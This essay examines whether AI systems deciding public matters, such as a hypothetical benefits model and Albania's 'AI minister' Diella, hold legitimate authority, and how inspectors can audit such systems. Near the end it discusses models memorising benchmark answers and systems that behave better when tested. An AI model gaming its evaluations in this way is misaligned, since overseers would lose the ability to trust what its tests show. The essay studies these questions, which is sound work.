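A caseworker who refuses a claim under the act easily passes both checks, but the contractor's engineer does not. If he decides how many missing medical records count as evidence that a person can work, no statute requires him to, and no minister has appointed him to an office. The model has no office either. An agency could fix much of this by writing the rule on missing records itself and making a named official answerable for it. It could also argue that the contractor's expertise justifies an exception, but that expertise is in training models, not in deciding who deserves support.

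Engel warns that the more a legislature relies on large commercial models to prepare rules, the more legislative power passes to the firms that own them. He sees serious competitors only in the United States and China, apart from the French company Mistral. Outsiders do not know how far the US and Chinese governments have influenced the models, and claimants elsewhere have no vote in either country.

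But AI could also shorten the chain of delegation. Engel expects it to let lawmakers write much more specific rules, which would move decisions away from administrators. If parliament used it to specify a few hundred kinds of medical evidence in the act, caseworkers and contractors would have less to decide for themselves. Elected members would then make more of the decision, provided they understood what they were voting for.

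### Central banks and courts

An official might object that voters do not elect central bankers either, or in most countries judges, and that people accept their decisions. Elected governments make these offices independent on purpose, because a minister facing an election may be tempted to cut interest rates too soon, and a party to a lawsuit should not be able to pressure the judge. If independence from voters is sometimes an advantage, a model unaffected by politics might have it too.

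These institutions still have mandates, though, and elected bodies can change them. The British parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1998, but the government sets the inflation target and can take back control of rates in an extreme economic emergency. Parliament could also repeal the arrangement. The European Central Bank's mandate is much harder to change because it is set in treaties that all the member states would have to agree to amend. This is partly why critics have long complained about the bank's lack of democratic control.

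The power to revoke works differently with courts. A parliament that dislikes a judgment can usually change the law for future cases, or begin the slower process of amending the constitution, but it should not reverse a verdict merely because it dislikes the winner. Judges also sign their decisions and give reasons that a higher court can examine. Judges can therefore decide individual cases independently while the rules remain under democratic control.

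The same arrangement could cover a benefits model. Parliament would authorise its use for a stated purpose and a fixed period, and ministers would stay out of individual claims. Parliament would keep the legal right to end the arrangement but would find that right hard to use. With only five caseworkers left, the agency would leave 95,000 claims a year undecided if it switched off the model. For withdrawal to be practical, the agency would need either enough trained staff or a second supplier, as well as ownership of its own records.

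### Whether the vendor needs a mandate

Scholars disagree about how much of this delegation requires a fresh decision by elected representatives. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Himmelreich opposes the call for new democratic institutions to govern AI. Wielinga and Buijsman follow him in defining that call as a demand for "novel or different forms of democratic governance" beyond those that states already have. In his view, the democratic authority that institutions already hold extends to the AI they adopt.

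Stone and Mittelstadt reply that outside experts who design a system often make policy without authorisation, and they give COMPAS as one example. They see a similar problem in GOV.UK Chat, an assistant powered by ChatGPT that the British government trialled in 2023. It only answered questions about government services, but they think OpenAI's control over how citizens reach those services gives the company a troubling and perhaps illegitimate power.

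Stone and Mittelstadt are closer to Himmelreich than this suggests. They agree that existing legislatures and regulators should govern AI, and they do not ask the public to vote on software design. They compare a vendor to an insurance company. Parliament and its regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and which kinds of discrimination are unlawful, but they let the company set each customer's premium. Similarly, elected bodies could decide who may build a benefits model and within what limits, and experts could work out how to comply.

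This is also their answer to the objection that ordinary people know too little to govern technology. They say that, in theory, legitimate power may require accepting poorer decisions. But they doubt that firms and agencies would adopt a system with such a serious drawback, and they think voters' representatives need only decide who holds the power and within what limits.

It remains disputed whether a general authority to run the benefits scheme covers the vendor's particular choices. A useful test is whether the vendor could have chosen differently without breaking the act or an agency instruction. If the contract requires the model to send any claim with missing records to a caseworker, the vendor has no discretion on that point and Himmelreich seems right. If the contract only requires an accurate model, and the vendor decides to treat missing records as a sign of fitness, it has made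 a rule for 100,000 people that no public official chose.

Himmelreich's defenders could point out that caseworkers also make many small judgements that nobody specifically approved, but a caseworker is a public official whose superior can correct him, whereas the vendor's rule applies to every claim and may be a trade secret. For choices of that size, Stone and Mittelstadt have the stronger argument. A minister who understood such a choice and publicly adopted it would give it much of the legitimacy it lacks.

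### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government claims to have gone further by giving a machine a ministerial post. The machine, Diella, began as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the world's first AI minister and promised, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". In a later interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he said that technology has no friends and fears no reprisals, whereas fair dealing is difficult in a country of cousins.

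The legal basis for Diella's role is thin. DW reports that the president approved a cabinet of 16 members that did not include Diella. Article 2 of a presidential decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. The Independent places that wording in the decree that made Rama prime minister, which AI World dates to 12 September, while DW connects it with the approval of the cabinet on 15 September. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) gives Diella's formal title as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. But Courthouse News reports that President Bajram Begaj stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post when journalists asked him whether the arrangement violated the constitution.

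DW also reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. On 18 September the government played parliament a video in which Diella's avatar answered this objection by saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members, who also disputed the result of that year's election, walked out.

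Read literally, Article 2 keeps a human in charge. Authority passes from the voters through parliament to Rama, who is responsible for Diella as a project. He would therefore be accountable for any decision on a tender, but the article contains no rule for choosing between bidders, and under German doctrine one would look for such a rule in a statute. A month after the appointment, DW found that the government had published no details of the training data, the code or the human supervision. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) criticised the lack of public debate and of any independent watchdog. Outsiders therefore could not rely on inspection instead, and had no way to check Rama's promise of incorruptible tenders.

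So far there may have been few results to check. DW found no evidence in October 2025 that Diella had a real decision-making role, and an information technology specialist it interviewed called it "just a chatbot". Later that month Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital children, meaning AI assistants for the Socialist Party's members of parliament. If only the governing party's members receive them, the opposition could fairly complain, on the equality argument, that public money is improving one side's ability to influence legislation.

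Diella has also led to a dispute about individual consent. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, says she agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania but never as a minister. She is seeking €1 million from the government. In early 2026 an administrative court in Tirana refused to order Diella's immediate suspension but allowed Bisha's case to proceed, Ta Nea reports. She argues that permission for one use does not extend to another, and voters could make much the same argument about a chatbot that is later made a minister.

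ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that Diella was still in development at its first anniversary and that a case about it was before the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors were also investigating the agency that built it for alleged bid-rigging. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, notes that the suspected tenders do not include Diella's own development and that no court has convicted anyone. Even unproven, the allegation exposes a gap in Rama's reasoning, because although software has no relatives to favour, the people who commission it and decide what data it receives do. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama defended the project at the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, saying that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible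 and the state more accountable.

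## Whether good results give a right to decide

Even if Diella awarded every tender honestly, or inspectors found that the benefits model decided claims better than any caseworker, this would not by itself give anyone authority. The inspection view also needs the premise that whoever decides best has a right to decide. Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson both defended something close to this premise, though neither was writing about machines.

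### Authority as a service

Raz's *The Problem of Authority* defends an account of how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to another person's. On this account, which he calls the service conception, an authority earns its position by helping people do what they already ought to do. Its core is the normal justification thesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy words it, someone normally has authority over a person who "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by accepting the authority's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Those reasons do not include the directives themselves.

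Raz also argues, in his dependence thesis, that authorities should base their directives primarily on reasons that already apply to their subjects and are relevant to what the subjects should do in the circumstances. An agency may therefore give some weight to its own workload, but refusing claims to meet a quota would clearly break this rule.

The normal justification thesis also has an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. In the encyclopedia's example, a team of government psychologists could choose better friends for Alf than he would, but it is still better for him to choose his own. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) describes a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well but does not care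 about slides easily meets the condition, though she might not if deciding about slides were an important exercise of her autonomy.

A directive that passes these tests replaces the subject's own reasons on the matter rather than being weighed alongside them. Placani compares such a directive to a court's verdict, which the losing party may not simply reargue.

The thesis is about what the subject should do, whereas refusing a benefits claim is mostly something the agency does. But the thesis can still apply, because the claimant has a reason to take public money only if she is eligible. Suppose that claimants who honestly judged their own eligibility would be right 75% of the time. The model is right about 95% of the 90,000 claimants with ordinary work histories, but only 60% of the 10,000 with irregular ones. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but by Raz's test the agency has authority only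 over the 90,000, because the other 10,000 would do better to trust their own judgment.

Raz accepts such piecemeal results, so he doubts that any state has all the authority it claims. He also thinks political authorities may be legitimate mainly because they can coordinate people. A fund that paid everyone who believed they were eligible might run out of money, so even the 10,000 have a reason to accept some common decision-maker. But that reason would support a caseworker just as well as the model.

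The theory also lets people disregard obvious mistakes. Critics say it is irrational to follow a rule when the facts of a case count against it. Raz replies that people do best by making exceptions only in clear cases, since otherwise they would have to reconsider every case. If the model refused a claimant because its records listed her as dead, she would not have to defer to it.

### Democracy as a means

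Arneson defends a purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt group him with Raz among those who think power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative could. On this account, elections justify a government because they produce better results than other ways of choosing one. If a feasible alternative produced better results, the same argument would support replacing elections with it.

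Instrumentalists compare the results of whole arrangements over time, which makes their view less reckless than it sounds. Suppose a model makes 4,000 mistakes a year and caseworkers make 8,000, but nobody can correct or replace the model once it is in charge. After five years the law changes, and the outdated model makes 15,000 mistakes a year for the next five. Over the decade it makes 95,000 mistakes, while the caseworkers would have made 80,000. An instrumentalist can therefore value the power to dismiss a decision-maker without thinking that voters have any basic right to it.

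Still, Arneson's account makes the voters' power depend on a forecast of who will make fewer mistakes. If the model would make fewer for as long as anyone could foresee, the account gives no further reason to keep the voters in charge.

David Estlund objects that knowing what people should do does not entitle someone to make them do it. Assuming that it does is the "expert/boss fallacy." Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this objection to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Even an agent that demonstrably produced better policy would not gain a right to govern by doing so. Rost notes that Daniel Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion without doubting that experts exist.

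Estlund also argues that rule by the knowledgeable fails a test of public reason, which requires a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. Thomas Mulligan replies that this test would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. He may be right, since reasonable people object to almost any arrangement. But his reply doesn't answer the expert/boss objection. Even if democracy were no better justified, someone who wanted to rule because of her expertise would still have to explain why expertise entitles her to rule.

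### Your friend's money

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people may have a moral complaint about decisions made for them even when the decisions are good. Their example is a friend whose money you would manage better than she does, who could still object if you took over her finances. They add that a good instinct for chess does not entitle anyone to make other people's moves.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to Raz on similar grounds. A client who follows her financial adviser's instructions will probably do better than if she relies on her own judgement, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the adviser authority over her. Yet it would be odd for the adviser to demand obedience, or for the client to have to answer to him if she ignored his advice.

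Raz replies that his thesis concerns only the power to create duties, not a right to be obeyed. This reply has limited force, because a duty on the client to buy the shares seems just as odd as a right of the adviser to be obeyed. His better reply is that people may choose not to pursue wealth, so the adviser is only telling the client what to do if she wants more money. He can also appeal to the independence condition, because deciding how to organise her own life may be more important than maximising her returns.

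An instrumentalist can agree that you may not run your friend's finances. But he argues that someone other than the claimant has to decide a claim on public money, and that it should be whoever will decide best.

The reply is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. Somebody must decide, but it doesn't follow that the best candidate may start without being chosen. A country must have a finance minister, but its best economist still has no right to walk into the ministry and start signing budgets.

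Simmons makes the same point about whole states. If one state annexed part of another against the inhabitants' will and then governed them justly, most people would still think the annexation wrong. Defenders of results-based theories answer that real annexing states nearly always bring violence and injustice, and that this affects how people react to the example. That may explain some of the reaction, but probably not all of it. Anna Stilz thinks such rule also violates people's interest in having institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities.

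### Two agencies with the same mandate

Suppose parliament creates a northern and a southern benefits agency under the same act. Each decides 50,000 claims a year, but the northern agency gets 4% of them wrong and the southern agency 12%. Does a claimant in the south have less of a duty to accept the agency's decision?

Raz's test gives both agencies authority if claimants would judge their own cases wrongly 25% of the time. The test compares an authority with the subject's own judgement, so the southern agency does not lose its authority merely because a better agency exists. On the results-based view that Stone and Mittelstadt ascribe to Arneson, the northern agency's record counts directly against the southern agency if the northern agency could feasibly take on the extra work.

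Under either theory, it is hard to say what happens if the northern agency starts sending decisions to southern claimants without being asked. A claimant might receive a refusal from one agency and an approval from the other, and she would do better by following either than by judging her own case. Raz could say that the southern agency prevails because it holds the money and people already coordinate around it. That is a sensible way to settle the conflict, but it favours the less accurate agency.

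Accuracy still matters. If the northern agency could keep its error rate while handling every claim, putting it in charge of the south would prevent 4,000 mistakes a year, and parliament would need a very good reason not to do so. Although its record gives parliament a reason to appoint it, the agency may not appoint itself.

The act that created both agencies raises a deeper difficulty for Raz. A citizen who understood disability policy better than parliament might do better by following her own judgement than by obeying the act, so the normal justification thesis would not bind her to it. Yet most people think the act binds experts too. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis fails to identify when a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012) adds in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that Raz cannot explain why democratic decisions should be sounder than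 others. If they are not sounder, a theory that bases authority on soundness gives people no special reason to obey them.

### An accurate system that nobody appointed

So far the university team has had no power, because people could throw its letters away. Suppose an engineer secretly connects the team's model to the agency's payment system. The model gets 1% of claims wrong, against 8% for the agency, and every claimant receives the model's decision on the agency's letterhead. The team can coordinate people as well as the agency did, and claimants do better by following the model's decisions, so the team appears to meet Raz's conditions.

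The model's authority makes little practical difference to a claimant it correctly refuses. She should not take the money anyway, because the act does not entitle her to it. Authority matters most to the 1,000 people a year whose cases the model gets wrong, since it would bind them to accept the mistake. The model's accuracy explains why there are only 1,000 of them, but not why they should defer to this team. Raz would answer that most of them cannot tell they are among the 1,000, so accepting the decisions is still their best policy. That is a reason to rely on the model, much as one relies on a doctor, and it would be equally strong if the team only published its opinions.

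Defenders of the theory can deny that the team has authority. Placani notes that, for Raz, the two conditions are not always sufficient and other moral considerations may count. Nathan Adams would require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. The team took over in secret, so it fails the requirement of trustworthiness. But defenders who make these additions concede that good decisions are not enough.

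Thomas Christiano's example suggests that they are right to concede it. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he will slow production by running it worse than anyone else they might appoint. He complies better with his own reasons by following their orders, so under the normal justification thesis the Nazis seem to have authority over him. Almost nobody would accept that. Some philosophers reply that the Nazis have a power to create duties for George but no legitimate authority. Even so, the test cannot settle who should rule, because an unjust regime can pass it by accident.

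An instrumentalist could consistently object to the secret takeover. If one team may seize the payment system because its tests went well, so may the next, and claimants will soon receive conflicting decisions from rival teams. A rule against unauthorised takeovers therefore produces better results. This is a strong argument for the rule, but it seems to misidentify the claimants' complaint, because they could object to the first takeover even if nobody ever attempted another.

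### Rule by those who know

Epistocracy is rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions. Jason Brennan argues that voters' ignorance would justify restricting political participation. Many opponents doubt that anyone could find suitable rulers. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that there is no way to identify politically competent people, so epistocracy cannot be put into practice. Robert Dahl thought that no group of humans could realistically have the knowledge and virtue that such rule demands.

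Another common worry is that knowledgeable people have other traits that distort their judgement. If they are mostly well off, for example, they may misjudge what benefit claimants need. Gibbons argues in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy* that the same reasoning applies beyond epistocracy, since a majority may have distorting traits too.

These objections concern human rulers, and some of them might not apply to a machine. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. That seems plausible for objections about social class, although a model trained on old case files could reproduce the prejudices of the caseworkers who wrote them.

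Donahue nevertheless rejects AI rule. He argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. If a country argues about disability for twenty years and then votes to support disabled people properly, its citizens have achieved something together. They could not claim that achievement if a machine had introduced the policy at the start.

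But with the machine, disabled people would have had twenty more years of proper support, and they might reasonably refuse to give that up for the country's moral education. Donahue's argument is therefore more convincing as one reason to value democracy than as a decisive objection to a much better alternative. It also mainly concerns who makes the laws, since a people could still be proud of a benefits scheme it had debated and voted for, even if a model processed the claims.

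Later work examines what exactly would be wrong with rule by experts or machines. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts or the public should decide which values AI systems follow. They consider whether leaving the decision to experts would create illegitimate authority or illegitimate coercion, and find the argument from coercion more promising. That argument succeeds only if a system's values can coerce its users, the coercion would be illegitimate, democratic methods can justify it, and expert methods cannot prevent the wrong. Coercion is easier to establish for a state agency than for a chatbot, because a claimant who gives the agency false information to get around a refusal may be prosecuted.

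Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements of good governance, and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these, by limiting the system's remit and keeping other institutions resilient. The other two, which need new political theory, are that citizens could not follow the system's reasoning and that even a benevolent system would dominate them if they could not effectively challenge it. A benefits model is far less powerful, and a parliament can still remove it. But if Rost is right, greater competence may weaken a system's claim to rule if it leaves people less able to control what the system does.

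### What competence earns

Competence sometimes seems to give someone a right to direct others. If a doctor comes across a road accident, bystanders should do as she says, although nobody appointed her. The decision cannot wait, no one with a mandate is there to make it, and her authority ends when the ambulance crew takes over. A benefits agency, by contrast, decides claims year after year under a parliament that can meet and vote, so the operator of a better model has time to ask for permission.

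Lazar describes another exception, in which the people with authority are determined to do something deeply unjust and someone else can stop them. If a minister ordered the agency to cut off payments to an ethnic minority, an engineer might well be right to keep them running. The importance of doing so would override her lack of authority, but it would not give her authority over next year's claims.

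In ordinary government, competence is mainly a reason to appoint someone, but it can also be a condition of staying in office. Stone and Mittelstadt explain that a grant of power can require its holder to use it correctly, so that a bad enough use falls outside the grant and is illegitimate. Such limits usually leave some room for error, because every decision-maker makes mistakes. Parliament could, for instance, let the agency use the model only while the model gets fewer than 5% of claims wrong.

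A fixed limit could lead to more mistakes, though. If the model's error rate rose to 6% and the caseworkers who replaced it got 8% of claims wrong, enforcing the limit would cause 2,000 more mistakes a year among 100,000 claims. Parliament would do better to require the model to make fewer mistakes than trained caseworkers would make on the same claims.

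## What inspecting a system's outputs can show

If competence is a reason to appoint someone, parliament needs to find out how competent the benefits model is. It could trust the contractor's account or send someone to check the model.

Demonstrated inspection has an object, a standard, an inspector, a sample and a published result, and it can go wrong at any of these.

### The parts of an inspection

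The object of an inspection is whatever the inspectors check. At the agency, this would be the decisions it actually sent to claimants between two dates, under one version of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader object for companies that build the most advanced AI. Auditors would also examine a company's hardware, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety, because testing one component may lead to the wrong conclusion about the whole organisation. The same could happen at the agency, since checking refusals would not reveal whether the contractor was selling medical records.

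The standard determines what counts as an error. The agency might count a refusal as wrong if the act would have required a trained caseworker with the full file to pay the claim. People will dispute any standard, but the agency should at least publish one before anybody draws a sample.

The inspector must be someone other than the operator, but can still be independent in one way and dependent in another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how far the auditor's own AI tools share components with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose parliament appoints and pays the inspectors, gives them a legal right to see the files, and has them recheck each claim by hand. They earn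 a 3 for both control and components. But if they work from logs that the contractor could have edited, they get a 1 for evidence, and so the audit gets a 1. Even careful inspectors cannot find errors that someone has removed from the logs.

Inspectors should check a random sample of the system's decisions, because a contractor who chose the cases could pick easy ones. The published result should include the number of cases and errors, the population the cases came from, and any cases the inspectors left out or could not finish.

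Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for a similar declaration because a record can be genuine and still incomplete. They describe a firm that kept verifiable records of 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the firm's tool had read exactly its maximum of about eight megabytes, so the records may have covered only the beginning of the content. Nobody had tampered with the records, but anyone who assumed they were complete could have been misled.

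Research on AI auditing often leaves out some of these parts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents specified no explicit role for an auditor and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. In American aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in a particular quality standard. More than 66% of the AI audits were still concepts or proposals, so the gaps may mostly reflect how new the field is.

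### Explanations, tests and self-reports

Inspecting a model's outputs can show how often it is wrong, but not much about why. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that someone who sees only a system's inputs and outputs learns very little about why it treated two cases differently. Inspectors could find 40 wrong refusals without discovering that missing medical records caused most of them. A claimant who gets an explanation learns why the model refused her, which she may need to know to challenge the refusal, but she doesn't learn how often the model is wrong.

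Inspecting outputs also differs from testing before release, which uses old or invented cases. Such tests are useful because they can stop a bad model before it harms anyone, but the claimants and the model may later change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Kroll and colleagues note that some systems even adjust their own rule after every decision, so a test from last month may have covered a rule the system no longer uses.

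The agency that operates the system probably knows it better than any outsider does, and its own report may be true, but it also has an interest in keeping the system running. Brundage and colleagues think third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how this has worked out in other industries.

### How many cases are enough

If a model gets a fraction p of its decisions wrong, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1% error rate would pass an inspection of 100 randomly chosen decisions with no errors about 37% of the time. Finding no errors in 100 decisions is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

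Statisticians often want the chance of such a lucky result to be no more than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p.

To show that the error rate is below 1%, inspectors must check 299 cases and find no errors. To show that it is below 0.1%, they must check 2,995, and for 0.01% about 30,000, again finding no errors. If an inspector can redo claims as fast as a caseworker decides them, at 1,000 a year, the first check would take one inspector less than four months. The second would take three inspectors a year, and the third would take thirty inspectors a year.

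Doctors use the same rule in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that a complication they have not seen in n patients (n > 30) could still have a true rate as high as 3/n. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication can therefore rule out only a rate above about 5%.

The figure of 3/n is an upper limit on the error rate and usually a poor estimate of it. If the inspectors had thought every error rate equally likely before the inspection, 299 clean cases would lead them to expect a rate of about 0.33%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits may backfire when people use them in later calculations. If the agency planned for 1,000 wrong decisions a year when it should expect about 330, it would hold back money it could have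 spent on benefits. The article recommends using everything already known about the likely rate and stating how uncertain the answer is.

Inspectors should also fix the sample size and the pass mark before they begin. If they find one error among their 299 cases, they can no longer rule out an error rate of 1%, and would need 473 cases with no more than one error to do so. The agency might then ask them to keep drawing cases until the result looked good, and every extension would give a bad model another chance to pass.

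Inspectors need far fewer checks to measure common errors. Checking about 200 claims from each agency would usually show that the northern one, which gets 4% of its decisions wrong, is doing better than the southern one, which gets 12% wrong. Enforcing a 5% limit takes more checks when the true rate is close to it. If the true rate is 4%, inspectors have to check about 1,500 claims to bring the margin of error down to one percentage point, but that is only 1.5% of a year's claims. Inspection is therefore a practical way to enforce the kind of limit that parliament might set for a benefits model, but it is much less useful for a system that could cause a disaster once in 100,000 decisions.

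### Small groups and missed errors

In a sample of 2,995 claims, about 30 will come from a group that makes up 1% of claimants. If all 30 decisions are correct, the formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/30), so the inspectors have shown only that the group's error rate is below about 9.5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes the same calculation for patients of a particular age or sex.

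The other 2,965 claims do not help. Suppose 1% of claimants have a certain rare illness, and the model is wrong about 9% of them and right about everyone else. Its overall error rate is 0.09%, which meets a standard of 0.1%. Yet 90 of the 1,000 people with the illness get a wrong decision every year.

Inspectors can draw extra cases from groups that worry them. With 299 clean cases from people with the illness, they could show that the group's error rate was below 1%. They could not show that it was below 0.1%, because this takes 2,995 cases and only 1,000 of these people claim each year. If they checked all 1,000 and found no mistakes, they would know exactly how the model had treated the group that year, but could infer only that its future error rate would be below about 0.3%. They also cannot draw extra cases from a group nobody has thought of, such as people whose records are in an old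 format.

These figures assume that inspectors notice every error in the cases they check. If they miss half, a model that gets 1% of claims wrong will appear to get 0.5% wrong, and they will need 598 clean cases instead of 299 to support the same conclusion. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, advises reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that they found none. The agency could test its inspectors by adding decisions it knows to be wrong to the sample and counting how many they catch.

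A second inspector helps less when both tend to miss the same errors. If each inspector misses an error with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss it with probability m² + ρm(1 − m). Ghanem and Al-Bander use this formula for an auditor that has the same blind spots as the system it audits, but it applies equally to two inspectors. If each misses half the errors, together they miss 25% when their misses are unrelated, 37.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 50% when it is 1. No number of inspectors is worth more than two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5.

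AI inspectors seem especially likely to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. They also estimate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find just 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but they calculated this figure from assumed values, not from faults counted in a real audit. Human reviewers are not fully independent either. In an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

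### Proving that the agency followed its rule

A claimant might accept that the model is accurate and still suspect that someone changed the rule to refuse her. Publishing the rule would not settle this, because she could not tell whether the agency had used it in her case. Kroll and colleagues want authorities to be able to prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that they made their decisions under an announced set of rules and applied those rules consistently.

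One tool for this is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a document in a sealed envelope. The agency runs a calculation on the file that contains its rule, and gets a short string of characters and an opening key. It publishes the string, perhaps in a newspaper, and keeps the rule and the key. Nobody can work out the rule from the string. If a court later orders the agency to produce the rule and the key, it can check that they match the string. The agency has no practical way to produce a different rule that also matches, so it cannot write a harsher rule in June and claim to have used it since January. The agency could still refuse to hand over the key or claim to have lost it, but a court could then assume the worst about the rule.

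A zero-knowledge proof lets the agency prove something about sealed documents without revealing their contents. The agency publishes separate commitments to its rule, the claimant's data and its decision. It then proves that applying the sealed rule to the sealed data gives the sealed decision. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the claimant's medical records or the contractor's trade secrets. If the agency does this for every claim using the same commitment to the rule, it proves that it applied the same rule to everyone.

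The proofs are better than sampling in one respect, because they can cover all 100,000 decisions. But Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently applied rule may still be bad policy. If the sealed rule wrongly treats a missing medical record as evidence that someone can work, the agency can prove only that it applied the same rule to everyone. If its data list a living claimant as dead, the proof will still be valid. An agency can also prove some facts about the content of a rule, such as that a person's score would have been the same if her gender were different, but someone has to decide which facts are worth proving.

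Later proposals show that officials can prove they followed a rule without showing that the rule is good. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes that judges, police and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions and prove that they behaved consistently, without alerting the people under investigation. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a way for a government to give citizens mathematical proof that its records comply with secret rules they are not allowed to read.

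Commitments may be most useful for protecting the sample. If the agency commits to each day's decisions before the inspectors choose which ones to check, it cannot quietly correct the chosen files afterwards. If an outside witness held the commitments, the inspectors' evidence would rise from about 1 to 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, but not to 3, because the agency could still have falsified a record before committing to it.

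### Wrong answer keys

Inspectors with a large sample and unaltered records still need to know the right answers, and even careful experts get these wrong. The best-documented recent examples come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that measure how well AI models can program. Both use problems from real software projects and count a solution as correct if it passes tests the model cannot see.

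OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 existing coding problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Most often, the tests required a detail that the instructions left out. For example, the tests for one problem required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

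OpenAI chose those 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the rate of serious flaws across all 500 is probably lower than 59.4%. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 had serious flaws, even though three experts had reviewed every problem.

GPT-5.2 also did suspiciously well, solving 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, which suggests that this material was in their training data.

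OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. The company's automated review identified 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers identified 249. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, while others accepted unfinished ones. The human reviewers judged that accepting unfinished work was the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

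Outsiders had noticed problems too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a private audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. Its author reported this to the test's maintainers and got no reply. Outsiders could check these tests because many of the problems were public, which also made it easier for models to learn the answers in training.

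A benefits inspection could fail in the same way. Suppose the inspectors grade a model against caseworkers' old decisions, 8% of which were wrong. A model that applied the act perfectly would score only 92%, and one that had learned the caseworkers' mistakes from the same files could score higher. The inspectors would do better to decide each claim afresh, using new evidence where they can get it and without seeing what the model or the caseworker decided.

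### Systems that recognise a test

Some systems, even unintelligent ones, behave better during a test than in normal use. Volkswagen designed engine software to defeat an emissions test, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

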